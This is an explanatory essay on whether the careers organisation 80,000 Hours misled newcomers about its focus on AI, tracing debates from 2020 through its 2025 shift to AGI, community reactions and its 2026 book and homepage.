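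Hilton replied that people can hold a view and still advise impartially. He gave the examples of CEA staff and local organisers, most of whom had a favourite cause but still ran events that welcomed everyone, and civil servants, who have political opinions but serve ministers of any party. He argued that an organisation could declare its own ranking of causes, keep it separate from its advice and build a strong culture of impartiality. Hilton also thought one central careers organisation with a broad remit would be clearer than several focused on different causes, and suggested that 80,000 Hours might lend its brand to others.

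Todd's point about misleading readers applies only if 80,000 Hours promotes work without saying how it ranks the problem. The job board already listed jobs in factory farming and global health, and 80,000 Hours could do this honestly by stating that it ranked other problems higher. Todd's stronger argument, which he called probably the most important, was that the organisation had only about 14 staff for six priority areas, and he believed that time spent on other causes would do far less good. This argument depends on his being right about the causes, and Hilton was less certain about them than Todd was.

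The comparison with civil servants works better for coaching than for a website. A civil servant helps carry out a minister's goals, whereas 80,000 Hours had its own goal and no more duty to be neutral than GiveWell, which Todd noted covers only global poverty. But someone who books a session with a careers adviser may reasonably expect help with their own goals. At the time of the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours measured its success by "plan changes", meaning people who moved into higher-impact careers at least partly because of its advice. A successful move into a priority path usually earned at least ten times as many points as a minor change. So even a sincere adviser could have a reason to prefer one answer, as the group organisers funded by CEA did.

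Michelle Hutchinson, an adviser who had joined in 2018, partly confirmed Hilton's impression, writing that the advisers had probably been too prescriptive in the past and had tried to correct this. She also offered a more innocent explanation. She knew more about preventing pandemics than about cybersecurity, for instance, and could suggest more contacts and reading, so a client might think she wanted them to choose pandemics. Hilton suggested that advisers spend most of the session asking questions, then openly switch roles and ask permission before giving an opinion. Hilton also cautioned against giving too much weight to the coaching session, since the coach was somebody they knew and may have assumed they were more convinced about the far future than they were.

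The pretended interest in AI suggests a different mechanism. When an organisation rejects most applicants and favours those suited to certain careers, applicants have a reason to say whatever they think will get them accepted, even if no adviser pressures them. Todd's post made the selection criteria much clearer, which helped people decide whether to apply but also made it easier to work out what to pretend.

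### The homepage

Another commenter noted that 80,000 Hours' front page offered to help people use their careers to solve "the world's most pressing problems" without mentioning longtermism, which many visitors would disagree with. The commenter thought this omission was probably the main cause of the bait-and-switch complaints, but added that a more explicit description might put off people who would have benefited from the general advice. Others suggested a new name.

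Todd conceded that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented itself as "a more general source of EA careers advice than we were". He regretted any disappointment this had caused and any delay to alternative services. He argued that problems mainly arise when an organisation mixes two strategies, serving the community's range of views and following its own views, without being clear about which it has chosen. Hilton then withdrew the remark that 80,000 Hours had clearly done something wrong, and accepted that the problems might have come from a period of transition.

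Todd's admission supports part of the representation charge, namely that 80,000 Hours for a time let people believe it served the whole movement. Its ranking of causes was public, but newcomers had to find it and realise how much it influenced everything else.

Some newcomers still didn't realise this several years later. After 80,000 Hours published its review of 2022, a researcher who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge in 2014 wrote on the forum that they had not understood how focused the organisation was on AGI until they started working in EA. By their count, a visitor had to read 22 paragraphs of the "Start here" page to learn that 80,000 Hours put existential risk first. A defender answered that the list of problems clearly ranked AI first, and that a reader who gets useful career advice loses nothing by not knowing the adviser's favourite cause. This is fair for general tips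 about choosing a job, but less convincing for someone about to apply for coaching, who might have gone elsewhere if they had known. 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025 to focus explicitly on AGI.

### Why the corrections overshot

80,000 Hours also made the opposite mistake, leading some of its most engaged readers to overestimate its focus on AI. In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, later its interim chief executive, informally asked several highly engaged EA members what they thought the organisation believed, and then asked the staff. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, the members thought it valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist work, two to five times more highly than the staff did, and that it wanted about twice as much of the community's labour to go to AI as it did. The poll was small and compared AI only with other longtermist priorities, so it does not show that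 readers misjudged how much priority 80,000 Hours gave to poverty.

To correct this impression, staff published longer lists of promising problems and careers, and a podcast interview with the researcher Ben Garfinkel that raised doubts about EA's focus on AI. They deliberately avoided writing that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because readers had taken an earlier post meant to reduce enthusiasm for earning to give much more strongly than staff intended. In 2020, Todd also released a step-by-step career planning process that did not depend on any particular cause. When announcing it, 80,000 Hours said it was wrong to think that everyone should rush into AI safety. Some readers who lacked the necessary mathematical skills had felt guilty that they could not.

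By July 2022, staff thought their recent content had probably overcorrected and understated how much AI mattered to them. One possible reason is that people with different knowledge of AI risk read the same pages. A regular forum reader who has heard about AI for years may need to hear that other work is valuable too. A student who has just found the website may never have heard of AI risk, and may assume that all the options on a long list are equally good. A change that gives one of them a more accurate picture can therefore mislead the other. The staff's own views may also have shifted towards AI in those two years, which would have made their earlier corrections look too strong.

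From 2017 to 2019, 80,000 Hours gave its closest followers an exaggerated idea of its interest in AI, which makes a deliberate plan to hide that interest less likely. But this does not excuse the later understatement, because the newcomers whom a bait and switch would affect were also the most likely to take a broad list at face value.

### How far the advice changed careers

The steering charge also depends on whether 80,000 Hours changed what people did. The organization's own evidence once suggested a strong effect. By the end of 2018, it had recorded over 2,000 plan changes and scored each at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how much good it expected its advice to have added. The 21 people with scores of 100 or more accounted for about half of the points. All the changes scored at 100, and most of those scored at 10, involved global catastrophic risks or "meta" work such as building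 the EA movement.

One example in the review closely resembles what critics describe. A Harvard law student who was already interested in EA planned to donate from a corporate law salary or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and introduced the student to people in the field, which led to an internship and then a job offer. Both the student and the organisation thought this would probably not have happened without 80,000 Hours. A critic might call this steering, while the student saw it as good advice, and the bare facts fit either description. Deciding between them would require knowing whether the adviser was open about preferring AI work and took the alternatives seriously.

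In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, interviewed some of the people who had made the most valuable career changes. She asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some gave it a much smaller role than the review had. She estimated that the organisation had overstated its effect on the tracked changes by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours accepted the criticism and called this the most important mistake it had discovered that year. Five of the changes it had scored at 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It had been too quick to credit itself with changing people's career direction, especially when they already had ties to EA and might have made the same move with help from friends or other groups.

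Some of the people who received coaching and later worked on AI were already heading into that work, so counting all of them overstates 80,000 Hours' influence. Critics who took the organisation's early figures as proof of its power over careers were relying on numbers that turned out to be too high, and that it had produced partly to persuade donors of its impact.

But the halved effect could still be large, and the steering charge is partly about what advisers tried to do. The revised estimate doesn't show whether they were open with their clients, and it counts only successes. In the 2018 review, staff said the effects missing from their figures included putting people off EA. They had begun tracking cases in which they made someone's career worse, and had found five. In a later user survey, about half of 2,138 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their social impact and 26 said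 it had reduced it, with some mentioning demoralisation or jobs that suited them badly. People who felt tricked and stopped reading would have been much less likely to respond.

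## The explicit focus on AGI and the reaction to it, 2025–2026

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would concentrate on helping people "work on safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, co-signed the post, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). The staff gave three main reasons. They thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms around AI, so people who entered the field soon could still influence both. And 80,000 Hours had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else.

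One commenter objected to a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that was cited as evidence for the first reason. An AI system could meet the forecast's definition of AGI largely by passing some benchmarks and assembling a complicated model car, without working on any task for days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Staff internally used Google DeepMind's definition, which is a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

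Two weeks later Bowerman described the tentative plans for each programme:

| Programme | Before | Plan in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | New articles on many problems | No new articles on subjects unrelated to making AGI go well |
| Podcast | About 40 per cent of main-feed content on AI over two years | About 80 per cent of episodes on AI |
| Job board | Staff looked for roles in several cause areas | A slightly higher bar for jobs outside AI safety, and more automated selection in global health, climate and animal welfare |
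| Advising | Already favoured people interested in AI risk | Much the same, with a higher bar for people not mainly interested in AI |

Luisa Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, said the day after the announcement that 80 per cent of its new content would be about AI, and that only about 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI. Critics sometimes mistakenly apply the 80 per cent figure to all new content. The planned share for articles was close to 100 per cent. The podcast has since at least met its planned share. Of the eight numbered interviews up to 80,000 Hours' *Will AI take power*, released in late 2026, seven were about AI and the other was about staying sane while working on problems such as human extinction.

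Much stayed the same at 80,000 Hours. Old articles remained online, though staff expected to promote them less. The job board kept listing work unrelated to AGI, and the career guide remained the main introduction. The organisation still called itself cause-impartial.

### What the announcement settled

The announcement addressed the complaint that newcomers had to search for 80,000 Hours' real priority. Less than three years earlier, staff had admitted that their recent content probably understated how much AI mattered to them. Cody Fenwick, who worked on the website, said the site still didn't reflect the urgency staff felt and that they wanted to communicate honestly about it. Neel Nanda, who had argued in 2022 for blunter EA pitches, thought it "far better to be honest about this" than to give "the mere appearance of openness".

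But the announcement strengthened another part of the critique, because Bowerman expected the website to keep sending new visitors to the general career guide first and to keep "impactful careers" as the framing on the front page. Staff might mention AI earlier in the guide and add a second route for people already interested in it. 80,000 Hours also went ahead with a commercial edition of the guide, partly because it would increase the organisation's reach and teach readers to think about impact, which would be "helpful for our new, more narrow goals as well".

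This plainly describes a broad appeal serving a narrow purpose, which is what critics object to. But staff had a respectable reason for the order, because someone who has learned to compare problems by their scale and by how many people already work on them can better judge the case for AI, and reject it if unconvinced. The charge of bait and switch depends on whether readers find out about the priority before they rely on the advice.

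Nick Laing, a commenter, thought it had been reasonable to refer students to 80,000 Hours while the organisation at least seemed open to a range of causes. Now that "all roads lead to AI", he said, it felt like "a bit of a bait and switch". An organiser at the University of Chicago said that even before the announcement, the group's organisers had felt uncomfortable telling students at the end of the introductory fellowship that 80,000 Hours was very good for advice on all types of EA careers, because they knew it was leaning heavily towards AI. In that case the misleading description came from the student group, and the announcement prompted its organisers to look for another adviser.

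Another commenter, Jason, thought Nanda's point about honesty overlooked that an adviser has to decide how far to influence clients before deciding what to disclose. A therapist, for instance, can hold firm views without pressing them on anyone. In 2020, Sam Hilton had made a similar argument about civil servants. Jason accepted that 80,000 Hours had never been purely client-centred, but thought it was moving further towards recruitment.

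### A separate brand for AI

The most popular comment came from Rockwell, who was excited about the AI work but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under another name. She argued that smaller projects could not quickly replace a careers service that had been refined over thirteen years, ranked high in search results and had the community's trust. Another commenter, Håkon Harnes, worried that mixing old pages about many causes with new ones about AI would confuse readers.

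Arden Koehler, who ran the website, replied that staff were considering a second site, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", but that she leaned weakly towards changing the existing one. A new site would take time to build an audience, and staff felt they had little. Koehler also thought a cause-impartial organisation should tell its existing audience which issues it considered most pressing. As for the confusion, she said the site was already inconsistent, because it claimed to give people the key information for a high-impact career but said too little about how soon AGI might arrive. Fenwick rejected another suggestion, that 80,000 Hours spin off its non-AI work, saying there was no separate part to spin off because the new strategy continued a direction the organisation had followed for many years.

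These replies partly concede Rockwell's point. The existing name was valuable because it reached people whom a new AI site would have to win over from scratch. One of them was Romain Barbe, who had managed the French translation of the career guide. He had found 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did good, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and AI received the largest share of his donations in 2024. Barbe gave this as a reason to keep the general brand. A critic could cite the same story as an example of bait and switch, although Barbe was glad of where he ended up. David Reinstein argued against keeping the brand general, because people might assume that 80,000 Hours was taking care of career guidance in global health, which would discourage others from offering it.

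80,000 Hours did create a separate brand for video. In July 2025 it launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported 5.1 million views for the film. By then the channel had over 150,000 subscribers, more than three times as many as the organisation's main channel. The team explained in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that it had opened with a story so that people would watch "even if they don't yet know who we are".

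Viewers can tell from the name AI in Context that the channel is about AI, so they can't complain that the subject surprised them. The channel's growth also weakens the argument that a new name would take too long to find an audience, although a video can spread on YouTube much faster than a careers website can earn trust.

### Should a central organisation back one cause?

The commenter zdgroff worked on AI full-time and shared 80,000 Hours' best guess that AI risk was the most pressing issue, but still opposed the change. He thought the choice of cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to commit entirely to one. He argued that ranking existential risk above animal welfare and global health requires longtermism, and perhaps "fanaticism", which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh everything else. He also cited an EA Survey finding that about 30 per cent of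 respondents would not have got involved in EA without its focus on their top cause.

Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough to prioritise without fanaticism, though doing so might require some concern for future people. She accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to reach new people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours from CEA, wanted organisations to act on what they believed. She also listed ways the decision could be a mistake, including damage to the EA community that she compared to "eating the seed corn".

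Part of this disagreement is about which organisations are central to the movement. CEA restated its commitment to a "principles-first" approach that favours no single cause, so the movement as a whole had not switched its focus to AI. But 59 per cent of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for anything else. Bowerman said the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into EA. That is a legitimate goal, but it does not change the organisation's role in bringing people into the movement.

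A later Substack essay, which the EA Forum's team reposted, warned that the soul of EA was in trouble. Its author saw comparing causes as the core of EA and thought 80,000 Hours was now "effectively saying the analysis is done". The author also questioned the defence that an explicit focus is more honest. Openly stating the focus was an improvement, the author argued, if the aim had always been to get people into AI. But if the aim was to help each person do the most good, the open-ended process mattered in itself, because someone's talent and drive might have made animal welfare the better choice, or a newcomer might have found an error in the case for AI.

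Koehler shared several of the author's worries but rejected this account of the strategy. She argued that every organisation needs a proxy for doing good, and that 80,000 Hours had changed its proxy from career changes in general to helping people make AGI go well. The internal plan was for the website to also teach readers to think impartially and compare the scale of problems, even if this made the site more complicated, because otherwise people might jump into any job with "AI safety" in its name. She added that Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, such as coups, the welfare of digital minds and loss of control. The author appreciated the effort but doubted that anyone could put both the process and the conclusion first.

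Koehler's examples show that 80,000 Hours was still prioritising, but all the comparisons she described were between problems related to AI. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers in other areas. Staff who study only AI are less likely to notice if malaria becomes the higher priority.

### Advance notice and conditions for reversal

Some people objected mainly to how 80,000 Hours made the decision. A young member of a university group wrote on the forum that 80,000 Hours had given no warning and held no public consultation, and that other careers services could have used advance notice to prepare. One commenter asked what notice would have achieved, given that 80,000 Hours was independent and unlikely to change its mind. Another called the announcement a "codification of what has been long true" and preferred its blunt honesty. This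 reply partly persuaded the critic.

80,000 Hours had no duty to put its strategy to a vote, but there is a stronger case that it should have given notice. According to Messinger, staff had discussed the change for more than a year, which suggests that they didn't rush it, but also that they probably had time to warn the groups that relied on them. Bowerman apologised to Laing for the hurt the post had caused and wished it had expressed more regret about what the organisation was giving up.

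The commenter untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to a broader focus if short timelines proved wrong, for example if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours had already promised to identify signs that the strategy was failing. Another commenter asked when it would do so and whether it would publish the signs. Neither commenter got an answer in the thread. 80,000 Hours (2026) said in its May 2026 strategy that it would change course if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it set no threshold.

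*We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030" on 80,000 Hours' website until January 2026, when staff changed this to "within the next decade" and disclosed the edit in a footnote. They now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but give neither period more than a 50% chance. These estimates are still consistent with the original claim that AGI by 2030 is plausible. Guests on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 were further apart. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, while Toby Ord thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

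### Who covers the other causes

80,000 Hours pointed people towards two smaller careers services. Conor Barnes, who ran its job board, described a rough division of labour in which 80,000 Hours covered existential risk, Probably Good leaned towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covered animal welfare. Commenters also recommended Probably Good for general advice, and it had just announced it was restarting one-to-one advising. One AI safety researcher who had previously hesitated to recommend Probably Good's website found it much improved.

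This left gaps, and 80,000 Hours itself suggested that somebody start a careers organisation for the parts of biosecurity and nuclear security that don't involve AI. Zachary Robinson, who led CEA, wanted cause-neutral career services to exist but said CEA lacked the staff to create them, and hoped Probably Good would take on much of the work. Laing called the alternatives "minnows" compared with 80,000 Hours. The difference in size matters because a student who has never heard of EA is much more likely to find the best-known organisation first, and can use the alternatives only if somebody there mentions them.

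### How 80,000 Hours addresses newcomers now

By August 2026, 80,000 Hours' homepage, headed *We’ll help you find a role that shapes the future*, opened with an offer to help people find "fulfilling careers that make a big positive impact". An advertisement for the new book followed, and then a ranking of five problems:

1. power-seeking AI systems
2. extreme power concentration, which AI could make easier
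3. engineered pandemics
4. great power conflict
5. factory farming

The list did not include global health. Below it, the site told visitors that they should "urgently consider working on making AI go well" and invited people interested in doing so to apply for personal advice.

This is a clear improvement on the old "Start here" page, where newcomers had to read much further to learn that existential risk came first. Visitors now see AI at the top of the first list, and people applying for advice can hardly miss what the advisers prefer. But the ranking doesn't show how much more pressing one problem is than another. A reader of the homepage could easily think that factory farming, listed fifth, was nearly as pressing as the risks from advanced AI, which 80,000 Hours describes in its strategy as the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin".

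Penguin Random House published Benjamin Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* in May 2026. The book became a Sunday Times bestseller and reaches people who have never seen the website. On its British page, *80,000 Hours*, Penguin promises a guide to "a fulfilling, AI-proof career". The American blurb for Todd (2026) adds that the most pressing problems "might involve unregulated AI as much as climate change". According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025, the new edition adds two chapters on AI, one on the job market and one on why AI is the most pressing issue facing society.

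The publishers do mention AI, but first as a threat to the buyer's own job. The blurb's "as much as climate change" is also much weaker than the organisation's view, though anyone who reads the whole book will learn that view before applying for anything. Some of the publicity still followed the older pattern. In an interview promoted by the Hoover Institution, Todd discussed job satisfaction, giving a tenth of one's income to save lives abroad, and David Nalin, whose treatment for dehydration has saved millions of children. On 80,000 Hours' own podcast that month, according to Qureshi's (2026) summary, he argued that AI research could be automated within a few years. The difference may partly reflect the interviewers' interests, and Todd's book covers both subjects.

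The narrower focus affects newcomers most through personal advice. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls. The next year it raised its bar further and began approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. In September 2026, *AI Uplift for Careers* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) introduced an AI adviser that anyone can use without applying and that can draw on every listing on the job board. People whom the human advisers turn away can get help from it instead. Outsiders could also use it to test the steering charge more easily, by describing the same skills with different interests, such as malaria, animals or AI, and comparing the advice.
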